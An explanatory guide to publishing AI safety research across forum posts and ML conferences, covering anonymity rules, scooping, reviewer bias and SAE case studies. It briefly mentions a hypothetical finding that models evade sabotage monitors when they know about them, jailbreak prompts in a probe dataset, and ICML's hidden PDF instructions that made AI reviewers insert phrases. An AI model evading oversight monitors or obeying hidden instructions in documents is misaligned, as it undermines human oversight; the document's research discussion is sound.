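NeurIPS gave the broadest permission in 2026. Authors could post a version with their names on arXiv, a personal website or social media, provided they didn't label it "Under review at NeurIPS". NeurIPS also warned that it might treat "aggressive advertising" of a paper under submission as a violation of double-blind review, but it didn't define the phrase. One forum post seems safe, since NeurIPS accepts posts on social media. A publicity campaign is riskier, and a joint project can start one by accident if the AI company's communications staff announce the result to a very large audience. The warning covers papers under submission, so a team that wants a big announcement should make it before the deadline or after the decision.

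In 2026, ICML let authors post their work on preprint servers and give talks about it, but they could not advertise it as an ICML submission until they had a decision. A forum post would be fine if it left out the conference's name. The rule is easier to break on a personal website, where a fellow looking for a job might list the paper as "under review at ICML" when "under review" would do. ICML may reject papers or sanction people for violations, and other conferences and journals can ask for the names of those responsible.

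ICLR 2027 allows a nearly identical version on arXiv, as long as the submission doesn't explicitly refer to it. Its guidelines don't discuss social media, but they exempt work on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)" from the ban on dual submission, and that description also fits LessWrong. Unlike ICML's guidelines, they don't ban naming the conference. It is still sensible to leave the name out, because ICLR hosts its anonymous submissions in public, and a reader who knew where to look could match one to the forum post in minutes.

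| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where authors may post a named version | arXiv, other repositories, personal sites, social media | Preprint servers; authors may also give talks | arXiv and similar sites |
| What authors must avoid | Labeling it as under review at NeurIPS; "aggressive advertising" | Presenting the work as an ICML submission; citing the named version in the submission | Referring explicitly to the named version in the submission |
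| Likely meaning for a forum post | Fine without the label or a campaign | Fine if nobody mentions ICML | Fine if the submission doesn't point to it |
| What happens to a rejected paper | Public only if the authors choose | Public only if the authors choose | Public, with the authors' names |

The rules may change for the next round. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, announces that the call for papers is out, with a deadline of January 22. A team aiming for ICML should read the call before posting anything.

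### From forum post to final version

If the monitoring team publishes a forum post on September 4 and submits its paper to ICLR later that month, it will need to keep the two separate for more than three months.

The forum post carries the authors' names but doesn't name the conference reviewing the paper. It can thank the mentorship program, link to the code and invite criticism. If the post describes a weakness an attacker could use, the team should tell the model's developer before publishing. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS expects authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, and the same caution makes sense for a post.

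The team can post a preprint next, which can also name everyone. If the team uses the NeurIPS template for a public version, it must choose the "preprint" setting rather than the one for accepted papers. The team shouldn't leave the upload until the last day before a job application or funding deadline, because arXiv's moderators may delay or reject it. All three conferences allow posting during review, so the preprint can follow the submission if necessary.

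The team then makes a separate copy for the reviewers. It has to remove more than the names on the first page:

- **Acknowledgments.** Thanking a mentor, a program or a funder can identify the authors as surely as a byline. NeurIPS tells authors to leave acknowledgments out until acceptance. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also requires authors to disclose financial conflicts when they submit, such as company funding for a study of that company's product, but reviewers don't see the disclosure.
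- **Links and code.** ICML warns that it may reject a paper without review if a link leads to a code repository showing an author's GitHub username. The team needs an anonymous repository or a ZIP file with names removed, including any in the code's comments.
- **References to earlier work.** Authors can cite their own earlier research, but in the third person, so "our previous work" becomes "the work of Smith and colleagues". They shouldn't cite the forum post if it reports the same study.
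- **Privileged access.** A sentence about testing "our company's unreleased model" reveals where at least one author works. The team may need to describe its access more vaguely and add the details after acceptance.

A team that posts its results publicly still has to keep its submission anonymous. ICML doesn't treat it as a breach if reviewers could identify the authors from a report elsewhere on the internet, but it rejects papers that reveal their authors explicitly or implicitly. A link to the team's code is therefore harmless in a forum post but could get the paper rejected if it appears in the submission.

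Once the reviews arrive, the team may spend about two weeks answering comments in two places. The mentor replies by name on the forum, but the authors have to stay anonymous on OpenReview, where outsiders who join the public discussion must give their names. A LessWrong reader trying to help could link to the original post there. The team can't prevent that, but it can avoid linking the paper to the post itself. If a reviewer asks for another experiment, the authors should put the result in their reply or the revised paper, without linking to a forum comment that already discusses it.

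If a reviewer asks for a new test, the team can report it on the forum without mentioning the reviewer. Writing "a reviewer asked us to test this" would reveal that the work is under review, and writing "an ICML reviewer" would break ICML's rule.

Rules for replies to reviewers vary too. NeurIPS doesn't let authors upload a revised paper during the discussion. It also bans links in replies, but if reviewers ask for code, authors can send an anonymous link to the area chair. ICLR lets authors revise the paper and share code in a comment that only reviewers and area chairs can see. A private comment could suit a company co-author, because code in the supplementary files or linked in the paper becomes public with the rest of the submission.

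If a NeurIPS workshop accepts the shorter paper, the team will present a poster under their own names in December, around the time ICLR announces its decisions. This is allowed, and the reviewers will probably have finished by then. If the decision is still pending, the team shouldn't advertise the ICLR submission on the poster.

After a paper is accepted, the authors restore their names, acknowledgments and code links, and update the forum post to point to the final version. NeurIPS also asks them to disclose support for the work and financial relationships that might appear to influence it, both covering the three years before submission. ICML publishes the originally submitted version and its supplementary material alongside the final one, along with the anonymized reviews and discussion. Correcting a claim in the final version won't hide the original, so every coauthor should read the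 submission draft as if it were already public.

### ICLR names the authors of papers it doesn't accept

Even if a team never posts a preprint, a version with their names on it may appear online, because ICLR reveals author names for every submission after its decisions. If a team withdraws a paper after the submission deadline, ICLR keeps the paper on a public page and reveals the names immediately, so withdrawing after harsh reviews reveals them sooner than waiting for a rejection would.

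This happens to many papers. ICLR rejected more than 8,000 submissions at the decision stage in 2026, and authors withdrew another 5,042. In explaining the 2027 rules, the chairs argue that authors who ask someone to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to publicly put their names to it, whatever the result. They think this matters more now that AI makes it easy to produce papers that nobody has checked.

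ICLR's policy of keeping rejected papers and their reviews public is harder on a fellow than on a professor. A rejected paper, with the reviewers' criticisms attached, may be the first thing an employer finds about a fellow, whereas a professor has dozens of accepted papers as well. A fair employer would recognize that most ICLR submissions aren't accepted. Still, the team should ask the fellow before submitting, since nobody can delete the record afterwards.

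If ICLR rejects the monitoring paper in December, the team may revise it and submit it to ICML by January 22. By then, a named version and the old reviews will already be public. ICML's reviewers aren't supposed to search for the paper, but they could find it by accident while looking up related work. Changing the title would make that less likely.

One study can produce a workshop paper, a conference submission with its reviews, and a forum post, and a curious reader can connect them. The submission only has to stay anonymous until the reviewers have decided.

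### Who had the result first?

Researchers worry about being scooped, which happens when another group publishes the same finding first. A public post gives the team a dated claim to the finding, which a confidential NeurIPS submission does not, although NeurIPS prohibits reviewers from using a submission's ideas until the work is public and the authors have given any permission needed. ICLR falls in between, because other researchers can cite an anonymous submission by its title and web address during review.

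A paper can still be accepted if another team publishes similar work first. Conferences treat work that came out shortly before the deadline as contemporaneous, meaning that the authors couldn't reasonably have built on it. For its May 6 deadline in 2026, NeurIPS counted work that appeared online after March 1 as contemporaneous. It generally wouldn't reject a paper because of a comparison with such work, though it still expected authors to cite it and compare results where feasible. Anything that had influenced the authors counted as prior work regardless of its date. NeurIPS also promised extra scrutiny of submissions that closely resembled a contemporaneous paper, in case of plagiarism.

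ICML doesn't require authors to discuss work made public in the two months before the full-paper deadline, unless the two papers share an author. Even then, a team doesn't have to treat a preprint of its own submission as competing work.

ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide was more lenient. It also used a two-month cutoff, but counted only peer-reviewed publications. Authors didn't have to compare their results with a paper that existed only on arXiv, however old it was, and reviewers couldn't reject a submission for leaving out the comparison. ICLR still encouraged authors to cite such papers if they knew of them.

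These differences could matter a lot to the monitoring team. Suppose a rival group puts a very similar monitor on arXiv on August 10, 2026. If ICLR still applies its 2026 rule, the team can submit in September without running a comparison. Waiting for ICML in January would give the team more time for experiments but increase the risk that its result no longer looks new. If ICML's window is still two months, the cutoff would be November 22, so the August preprint would count as prior work and the team would have to explain what its own paper adds.

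Conferences differ on whether a forum post counts as prior work. ICML's wording covers "works that have been made public", which plainly includes forum posts. NeurIPS refers to papers that appeared online and doesn't distinguish between arXiv and formal publications, so an area chair might or might not accept a detailed LessWrong post as a paper. Under ICLR's 2026 guide, a post would count for no more than an arXiv preprint, and authors could omit a comparison with it.

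A post therefore protects the team's credit less than the team might hope. If the team posts on September 4 and a rival submits to ICML in January without mentioning the post, only a reviewer who has seen the post can object. If the rival submits to ICLR in September, both papers can go ahead. The post does let the team show that it had the result by September 4, which is useful in an argument over credit even if it doesn't affect either paper's acceptance.

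If the team posted about a small pilot study in July and the paper reports a much larger one, the post is arguably separate earlier work, and the team should cite it in the third person. If the post and the paper report the same experiments, the post works like a preprint and the submission shouldn't mention it. Many cases will fall between these two, and the team can ask the program chairs about them.

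### Do reviewers find the public version?

*To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that over a third of reviewers searched online for preprints of papers they were reviewing. All three conferences now discourage this. NeurIPS calls it an active violation of double-blind review, and ICLR recommended in 2026 that reviewers ignore any arXiv version they saw. ICML bans reviewers from looking for the submission and asks them to read it at least once before searching for related work, but admits that it can't enforce the ban.

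Reviewers who don't search for a paper can still recognize it from a mailing list, a talk or a forum. This is probably more common in AI safety than in machine learning generally, because people qualified to review a paper on monitoring often read the Alignment Forum. Without a public version, it is harder to guess who wrote a paper. A 2018 study found that most reviewers couldn't correctly identify authors, though software in a 2019 study could identify very prolific authors from their text with up to 87% accuracy.

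Earlier research also suggested that recognition helps authors. A 2017 comparison of single-blind and double-blind review found that reviewers who could see names significantly favored well-known authors and institutions. In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reported that papers with popular preprints got higher scores and were accepted more often, and that less confident reviewers were especially likely to favor famous authors.

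The most detailed recent evidence comes from natural language processing. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) analyzed 1,923 reviews written between late 2023 and mid-2025, all of accepted papers. They divided institutions into three tiers by how many papers each had published: the top 50, the next 200 and the rest. They compared papers with and without a preprint online that named the authors, and reviewers who said they knew who the authors were with reviewers who didn't know.

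| Average score out of 5 | No preprint | Preprint online | Authors unknown | Authors known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 institutions | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.21 | 3.47 |
| Next 200 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 3.26 |
| All others | 3.20 | 3.29 | 3.12 | 3.22 |

Papers from the top institutions scored 0.26 points higher when reviewers knew the authors. The differences for the other two groups were much smaller and not statistically significant. This pattern is the study's strongest result, and it fits the idea that reviewers respond to a famous name rather than to familiarity in general.

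The result for preprints is less clear. Pranav and colleagues conclude from a regression that top institutions gain more from having a preprint online than lower-ranked ones do. But in the plain averages, the middle group gained 0.24 points, slightly more than the top group's 0.20. The middle group's gain wasn't statistically significant, but that may only be because it had fewer papers.

The study can't show that preprints cause higher scores. Authors may be quicker to post their best work, in which case the scores would differ even if no reviewer ever saw a preprint. Pranav and colleagues argue that looking only at accepted papers controls for quality, but some accepted papers are much better than others. Because the study leaves out rejected papers, it also can't show how often recognition turns a rejection into an acceptance. It includes only reviews that people agreed to share, and those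 who received or wrote bad ones may have refused.

Recognition also affected reviewers' comments. For papers from the lowest-ranked institutions, the share of reviews with vague complaints that something was unclear fell from 49% to 28% when reviewers knew the authors. For papers from middle-ranked institutions, reviewers demanded comparisons with a particular model, without giving a reason, in 24% of reviews when there was no preprint and 4% when there was one. A language model classified these comments, and it makes mistakes, but the same model was used for both groups. A little-known team may therefore get more useful reviews if reviewers know who it is, even if its scores hardly change.

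### The ban that ACL tried

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences in natural language processing, once had a much stricter rule. Starting in 2018, authors could not post or discuss a preprint between one month before the submission deadline and the decision on their paper. ACL wanted to stop reviewers from favoring famous authors and institutions.

A rule like this would have barred the monitoring team from posting its results for about 16 weeks, from August, a month before ICLR's deadline, until the decision in December. The mentor could not have posted them in early September.

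Critics of ACL's rule similarly complained that early-career researchers couldn't show their work to employers and had to stay quiet if a competitor published something similar. They also said well-funded groups could get around the rule by finishing a paper early and posting it just before the ban began. ACL surveyed its members and abolished the ban in February 2024. Its central reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, now allows named preprints if authors declare them at submission. It also offers to publish an anonymous preprint, which gives authors a public date without naming them. A fellow who needs to be noticed would gain little from that option.

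Authors quickly took advantage of the change. Pranav and colleagues checked almost 47,000 papers from ACL venues and found that the share with a preprint online during review rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. In 2025, the share was 52.2% for the top 50 institutions and 35.8% for the lowest-ranked group. Both had been below 8% in 2019.

Pranav and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers, most of whom were indifferent to the ban's removal or supported it. Some from less wealthy countries thought travel costs and a lack of mentoring mattered far more. Pranav and colleagues conclude that the ban reduced some of well-resourced groups' advantages, but they found no evidence that it protected underrepresented researchers.

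That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The review data compare papers with and without preprints, not years with and without the ban, so the verdict on the ban rests largely on the interviews and a survey of 75 people. If reviewers give famous institutions an extra quarter of a point, everyone competing with them for a limited number of places is worse off, even if their own scores don't change. The ban may still have done more harm than good, since it silenced everyone for months and only partly reduced the bias it was meant to prevent.

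### Should safety findings come out early?

The best reason to publish a safety result before review is that people outside the conference may need it. If a monitor misses half of the sabotage attempts by a model that companies are using now, those companies should know in September rather than April, when ICLR meets.

In the survey, about half of the respondents liked sharing work sooner, but more than half thought research in their field was moving too fast. An early post can also spread a mistake that a reviewer would have caught. The team can reduce this risk by stating what it hasn't tested and correcting the post when a problem turns up, although some readers will never see the correction.

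Fairness is a harder problem. In the survey, 76% agreed that public preprints help authors at well-resourced institutions more than others. One reason is that attention depends on who shares the paper. An interviewee in West Africa described a race for visibility in which people who already have a platform gain more. Among respondents from the countries with the fewest publications, 58% didn't promote their papers at all, compared with 10% from those with the most. Safety researchers seem to be among those who benefit. In a group of research areas that included safety and alignment, 22% promoted papers before submitting them, compared with 7% in a group that included machine translation and work on languages with little data. The survey had only 75 respondents, so these percentages are rough.

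A joint project may have both kinds of author. The fellow is unknown, but the AI company's name could impress a reviewer as much as a top university's, and the fellow would benefit too. An equally good paper by a team without a famous partner would not get that advantage.

Asking safety researchers to stay silent until the decision would be a poor remedy, because officials and companies would wait months for a result so that reviewers might be slightly less biased. Researchers could probably avoid much of the unfair advantage by publishing their findings without promoting them, which would still provide most of the public benefit. One interviewee doubted that a preprint affects reviews much unless it becomes very popular on social media. The monitoring team could publish its post in September, answer questions about it, and send it directly to the people who run monitors. It could also give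 the anonymous submission a different title and ask the company to hold its own announcement until ICLR has decided.

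## What happens to findings that do not fit a paper?

By the end of the summer, the monitoring team might have one good result, a few failed experiments, a suspicion that nobody has tested properly, and notes that only the company can use. A forum post has room for all of this, but a conference paper has eight or nine pages of main text, and reviewers expect those pages to support a clear claim.

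### Cutting an investigation down to one claim

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Neel Nanda advises authors to build a paper around one to three specific, new claims on a single theme. They need rigorous evidence for each claim and a reason for readers to care, and everything else in the paper should support the claims. The advice is meant more to help people find the truth than to get them into conferences. Researchers who must state a claim in one sentence soon notice whether their experiments support it.

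*Common research advice 2*, a LessWrong post by a research mentor, describes a typical draft by a junior researcher as many paragraphs of seemingly disconnected ideas with 5 to 10 figures. The mentor advises authors to write down precisely what they want to express, but warns against taking this too far.

The monitoring team could list everything it thinks it has learned, then cross out anything that rests on a single run or one person's impression. Suppose the best-supported finding left is that a monitor catches less sabotage when the model has information about the monitor. The team writes down the objections a reviewer would raise and spends its remaining weeks on experiments that address them. It then removes from the main text anything that neither supports the finding nor addresses an objection.

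| What the team has | Why it leaves the main text | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| A specially trained monitor that worked no better than a simple one | It doesn't help to show the effect of knowing about the monitor | An appendix or a forum post |
| A hint that the model writes shorter reasoning when it knows about the monitor | The team saw it in only a dozen transcripts | A forum post that invites others to test it |
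| An argument that monitoring will get harder as models improve | The experiments don't test it | A forum post or a position paper |
| False-alarm rates on the company's own coding tool | Only the company can act on them | An internal memo |

Findings that don't fit in the main text can go in an appendix, which NeurIPS doesn't count toward its nine-page limit. But NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read supplementary material, and few later readers will look there for a failed experiment.

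### A result that reversed on the way to a paper

A project on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows what a paper can add. An SAE is a tool for interpreting a language model. It breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of signals, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each signal stands for a concept people would recognize.

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both from MIT, tested SAEs during a two-week research sprint in Nanda's MATS group. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict something about the text, such as whether a headline ran on a front page. Some probes used the SAE's signals and others the raw activity.

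The results on sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes first appeared in a forum post covering over 60 datasets and one language model. SAE probes beat ordinary probes in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. They won on over 40% of datasets when 30% of the training labels were wrong. The post acknowledged that ordinary probes usually did better, but concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's toolkit.

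A few months later, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They had expanded the study to 113 datasets, repeated the main tests on a second model, and made the comparison fairer. In the post, they had used test results to choose both the SAE and the best ordinary probe. For most of the paper's tests, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then measured it on separate test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the choices and checked whether the test score rose.

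With plenty of training data, an imagined user picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either, and their earlier advantage with wrong labels disappeared.

The SAE probes' results depended heavily on the baseline. When the authors let SAE probes use a whole text instead of only its last word or word fragment, their win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when an ordinary probe could use the whole text too. The post's most appealing example had a similar problem. The authors had used an SAE signal to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset ended with a period more often than the human ones, so a probe could tell them apart by punctuation. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe.

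Papers also usually include **ablations**, tests that remove one component at a time to see which ones matter. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that SAE probes did badly on unfamiliar data because the probes relied on misleading signals. They took the eight signals that best separated the two classes, had an AI model rank them by relevance, and built probes from fewer and fewer of them. In two of the three tasks, a probe using only the most relevant signal did better than one using all eight, so misleading signals were probably part of the problem in those tasks.

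In surveying related work, the authors looked for other studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task and found only two. The studies that reported success each examined a single example in detail, and the quality of their comparisons varied. The survey gave readers a reason to care about another negative result, which the post had not needed to do.

The authors published a second forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, to accompany the paper. In it, they admitted that they had wanted SAEs to win and that promising results had repeatedly "tricked" them until they tried a stronger baseline. They thought that researchers should find successful uses for current SAEs before putting more work into them, but that a future version might still prove valuable. They added that existing software made it much easier to spot flaws in a dataset with SAEs, even though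 ordinary probes could find the same flaws. The paper's abstract has a narrower caveat, that SAEs might be useful for other tasks.

The original post has about 3,000 words, including footnotes. The paper, which Kantamneni and colleagues published at ICML 2025, has a full conference-length main text and at least seven appendices. If they had stopped after the sprint, their readers would have been left with a conclusion that they soon abandoned. A team can run a stronger baseline without writing a paper, but expecting reviewers to ask for that baseline gives it a good reason to do so. Kantamneni and colleagues also put the new conclusion at the top of the old post, where people who follow old links will see it.

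### A narrower paper from a broader project

Other teams publish a post to explain why they are doing the research. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes work on model diffing from a MATS extension phase. Model diffing means comparing a model's internal workings before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that can, for example, turn a basic language model into a chatbot.

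The researchers began by asking whether OpenAI could have avoided releasing an update that made its model absurdly eager to flatter users, and suggested that model diffing might have caught the problem. The rest of their post covers their motivation, early results from several related tools, and their next steps.

The same three people and two co-authors also wrote *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) for the main track of NeurIPS 2025. The paper focuses on one tool, the crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of concepts for the two versions of a model. Earlier researchers had found concepts that seemed to be missing from the original model. The paper deals with errors that can arise because crosscoders, like SAEs, describe a model with only a few active concepts at a time.

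The team makes a much larger claim in the post than in the paper. In the post, it suggests that this kind of research might one day catch a bad product release. In the paper, it tries to make one research tool more reliable, and it claims in the abstract only that model diffing is a promising way to interpret behaviors that fine-tuning introduces. Reviewers can check whether a crosscoder makes a particular error, but not whether OpenAI would have delayed an update.

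The team had also presented the work at an ICLR workshop in 2025 as *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*. That title emphasizes the concepts the team could find rather than the problem with the method, which is the emphasis of the NeurIPS title. The forum post came out on June 30, after the workshop and the paper's first preprint. It didn't have to establish the result, so the team could use it for plans and larger hopes that the paper had no room for.

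### A negative result that stayed a post

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tested SAEs, but published the results only in a 2025 post. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced it as a list of "snippets" that they didn't consider a good fit for a paper but thought other researchers might find useful.

The team wanted to know whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intentions. They trained probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

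Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new requests. A probe using one SAE signal couldn't even learn the training examples. A probe using about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. SAEs did help the team notice formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples, which it then removed.

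Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while. They called their own result "disheartening" but wrote that it would not have been enough by itself to justify the decision. They also relied on negative results from other projects, including Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. That paper wasn't completely independent evidence, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both projects.

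The post also contains material that would normally end up in an appendix or a private folder. The team compared several ways of training SAEs on chat data and mostly found no clear difference. It also described a new training penalty that it hadn't fully checked, a gap that could reasonably have led a reviewer to reject a paper. When a reader questioned the penalty, one of the authors replied that the team would probably have tested it more if it were continuing with SAEs, but thought it better to release the idea than not.

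Other researchers still criticized the work. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten an ordinary probe on this task. Marks thought the experiment was valuable but showed a limit of interpretability in general more than a flaw in SAEs. One of the authors replied that several failures had led to the change of plan, and admitted that it was awkward to explain an overall change of mind alongside an experiment that was only one reason for it.

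LessWrong's moderators chose the post for special promotion, partly because the authors had reported both a negative result and how it changed their plans. So a negative result can reach plenty of readers in a post, while in a paper it can be overlooked. Another commenter in the discussion with Marks recalled finding in MATS in 2023 that ordinary probes classified text well but mostly relied on spurious patterns, and that researchers couldn't use them to steer a model's behavior. The finding appeared only as one figure in a much larger paper. In hindsight, the commenter thought a separate paper might have helped.

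### How general should the answer be?

To decide what their team should work on next, Smith and colleagues needed a fair test on a task they cared about. They didn't have to prove that SAEs fail everywhere. Kantamneni and Engels described their aim as providing "a single rigorous data point", but they tested 113 datasets and replicated their main results on another model.

An academic usually needs findings that apply broadly. In its guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to consider whether others are likely to use or build on the ideas. A safety nonprofit may want to answer a question about only one company, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

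In the monitoring project, the mentor might want to know whether the company should rely on this monitor for the model it is about to release. Answering that requires hundreds of realistic tasks and a careful count of false alarms on one model. The student would rather test four models on fewer tasks, to show that the effect isn't specific to one model. The two designs can share code and some experiments, but the fellow has to split their time between them, so the team should decide in June how many weeks each one gets.

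NeurIPS has a "Use-Inspired" category for papers that may suit both academics and safety organizations. The research must address a real need outside the conference, and reviewers should accept unusual datasets and measures that fit that need. Authors must also explain why their choices work or fail, so that others can learn from them. A paper that explains why monitors miss sabotage in long coding tasks might qualify, but one that only reports whether a particular company should use a monitor would not.

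Marks's objection also applies to the mentor. A result can be good enough for one decision and still be weak evidence for a general claim. After testing a single model, the mentor can tell the company not to use the monitor, but shouldn't write a post saying that monitoring doesn't work.

### Dividing the output

The simplest arrangement is to publish **one paper with accompanying posts**, as Kantamneni and Engels did. An early post attracts criticism before the team has finished its experiments, and a later one can include the opinions and practical lessons that the paper leaves out. The later post takes fairly little work because the authors already have the evidence and figures.

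A nonprofit whose readers want to see every test may prefer to publish a long report and draw a short paper from it. The monitoring team could publish 40 pages on how the monitor performs on one model, then test the most surprising result on other models for a nine-page conference paper. The report would serve the officials and companies that the mentor wants to reach, and the student would already have most of the paper's methods section. The paper would still need its own baselines and the tests on other models, because condensing the report doesn't make its evidence more general.

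The company co-author may need an answer long before either document is ready. **An internal memo** can give colleagues the result within days and include confidential product details. The team can later remove those details and publish the rest, if the company agrees. DeepMind's snippets have a similar style, describing separate pieces of a team's work without combining them into one argument.

DeepMind's team also publishes such material on LessWrong, in a series called *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. The team published its first update in both a summary and a full version. With a series, researchers don't have to decide whether each small finding deserves an announcement.

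Any of these plans can fail if nobody is responsible for the findings left out of the paper. A paragraph on each failed approach is worth adding when the fellow organizes the code at the end of the program.

### How many papers can one study become?

ICML and NeurIPS both limit how far authors can split one study, and ICML made its rule stricter in 2026.

NeurIPS calls submitting two or more very similar papers, hoping that one is accepted, "thin slicing". It treats any other archival submission with overlapping authors as prior work, and may reject both papers if publishing one would make the other too small an advance.

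*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, a blog post by ICML chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains the conference's version of the rule. All papers that an author submits to the conference count as prior work for one another. If the papers are on related topics, authors must cite and discuss each one in the others and give reviewers anonymous copies. ICML may reject every submission by authors who break the rule.

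The monitoring team could therefore write one paper about how models behave when they know about a monitor and another about a new collection of sabotage tasks, if each would be worth publishing without the other. It couldn't split the results for four models between two papers. The rules don't affect its forum posts or non-archival workshop papers.

The penalties are a particular risk for senior co-authors. If a professor's name is on ten ICML submissions and one of them is a thin slice of a larger project, ICML may reject all ten, even if the professor didn't know. A mentor with several fellows on related projects faces a similar risk. Because the mentor is an author on all their papers, the fellows have to discuss each other's work, though they may never have read each other's drafts. The mentor should ask in advance what everyone plans to submit.

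### Conference outlets for unusual results

In 2026, NeurIPS asked main-track authors to choose a contribution type, which tells reviewers how to apply the usual criteria. Getting accepted is not easy under either of the two types that seem best suited to findings left out of other papers.

**Negative Results** papers at NeurIPS must analyze a failure in depth, report a finding that changes how researchers approach an important question, and contradict a popular belief, but they don't have to offer a solution. DeepMind's SAE result was surprising enough to have a chance of acceptance, but Smith and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the SAEs had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept. Reviewers might well have asked them to find out. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper fits the category better, though ICML accepted it in 2025 without any special category.

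**Concept & Feasibility** is for highly original ideas that are too big to validate in one paper. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new kind of neural network that its inventors tested mainly on simple images of handwritten digits. Reviewers still expect strong support for the claims, and under the guidelines, partly supported ideas belong in workshops. The monitoring team's argument about future models would need much more evidence to qualify.

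Authors can't change a paper's type after submission or submit the same paper under two types. A team with an ordinary result should choose "General", because both of these categories have a higher bar for significance and originality.

ICLR's blog post track is more open to failed experiments. Its *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 invited posts on topics including "cool research ideas that you tried but did not work out". Submissions were due on December 7, 2025, with decisions on February 21. ICLR reviews the posts, and if a post is accepted, its authors can present a poster at the main conference. ICLR also discourages elaborate graphics, so a fellow wouldn't need a designer.

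Authors may not use the track to advertise their own past publications, which rules out an accessible summary of the monitoring paper. A post about the specially trained monitor that didn't work would be a better choice. A hiring committee would probably value the post less than a paper, but the fellow could present a poster on an experiment that the paper had no room for.

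## What do conferences require of authors from outside universities?

Conferences can reject a paper before review if the team breaks a rule about accounts, author lists or reviewing duties. University groups usually know these rules, but a fellow without a university email address, or a nonprofit researcher who has only written forum posts, may discover them a few days before the deadline. The strictest rules are new, and organizers adopted them mainly because submissions are growing faster than the number of people who can review them.

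### Accounts and author lists

Every author needs an OpenReview profile. People who sign up with an institutional email address get one immediately, but anyone else may wait up to two weeks for approval. ICML suggested that new users register by January 8 this year, 15 days before its abstract deadline. NeurIPS required all authors to have a profile when they submitted their abstract. ICLR gives authors until the full-paper deadline to create an account.

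In the monitoring project, a fellow with only a personal email address should register by September 4 to be sure of having an account by the September 18 abstract deadline. A fellow with a program address may lose it in August, and the student may lose a university address after graduation, so both should add a personal address to their profiles.

The profile also has to be accurate. NeurIPS uses it to avoid assigning papers to reviewers with a conflict of interest, such as people who have shared an employer or written a paper with an author in the past three years. It asks authors to list every affiliation, including part-time consulting, and may reject a paper if an author's profile is out of date. A fellow who has been at a university, a mentorship program and a nonprofit in those three years should list all three.

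Author lists close at the abstract deadline. ICLR makes "no exceptions whatsoever", and NeurIPS doesn't allow additions or removals even after it accepts a paper. ICML approves written requests for changes only in exceptional circumstances. Authors can still reorder the names until the full-paper deadline at ICLR and until the final version at NeurIPS.

Early author lists help organizers check for conflicts before they assign reviewers, but they are awkward for joint projects, where people often join or leave partway through. If someone takes over the fellow's experiments in November and runs the test a reviewer asked for, the team can only thank that person in the acknowledgments. If the company decides in October that its researcher can't be an author, the team can't remove the name and may have to withdraw the paper. ICLR deletes a paper only if the authors withdraw it before the full-paper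 deadline, so everyone should agree to the list before September 18. After a rejection, the team can change the list for the next conference.

### Reviewing other people's papers

Most submissions must name a reciprocal reviewer, an author with a suitable publication record who agrees to review other people's papers. ICLR requires at least one author of each paper to sign up for at least three reviews, and anyone with three or more submissions must write at least six. In 2026, ICML let one person serve as the reciprocal reviewer for at most two papers and required everyone with four or more submissions to review. Both conferences exempt a paper from this requirement to name a reviewer if none of its authors is qualified.

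Joint projects will often have an author who is qualified to review, and the team must then provide reviews. Suppose the company researcher is the only member of the monitoring team who has published at a major conference. That person has to write three reviews between late September and early November, perhaps during a model launch. If nobody on the team registers to review, ICLR will desk-reject the paper, which means rejecting it for breaking a rule, regardless of merit. NeurIPS bans reviewers from passing their work to others, so a busy reviewer there can't ask a student to help.

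A conference can also reject a paper because of how its reciprocal reviewer reviewed other papers. ICML rejected 497 papers this year, about 2% of submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how the organizers caught these reviewers. ICML had two policies, one that banned AI in reviewing and one that allowed some help, and it applied the ban only to reviewers who had said they would accept it. The organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told an AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

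They found 795 such reviews by 506 people, 398 of whom were reciprocal reviewers for the 497 papers. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They say the method probably caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave a chatbot the PDF and copied its answer. The reviewers' co-authors also lost their papers, even if they didn't know about the chatbot use.

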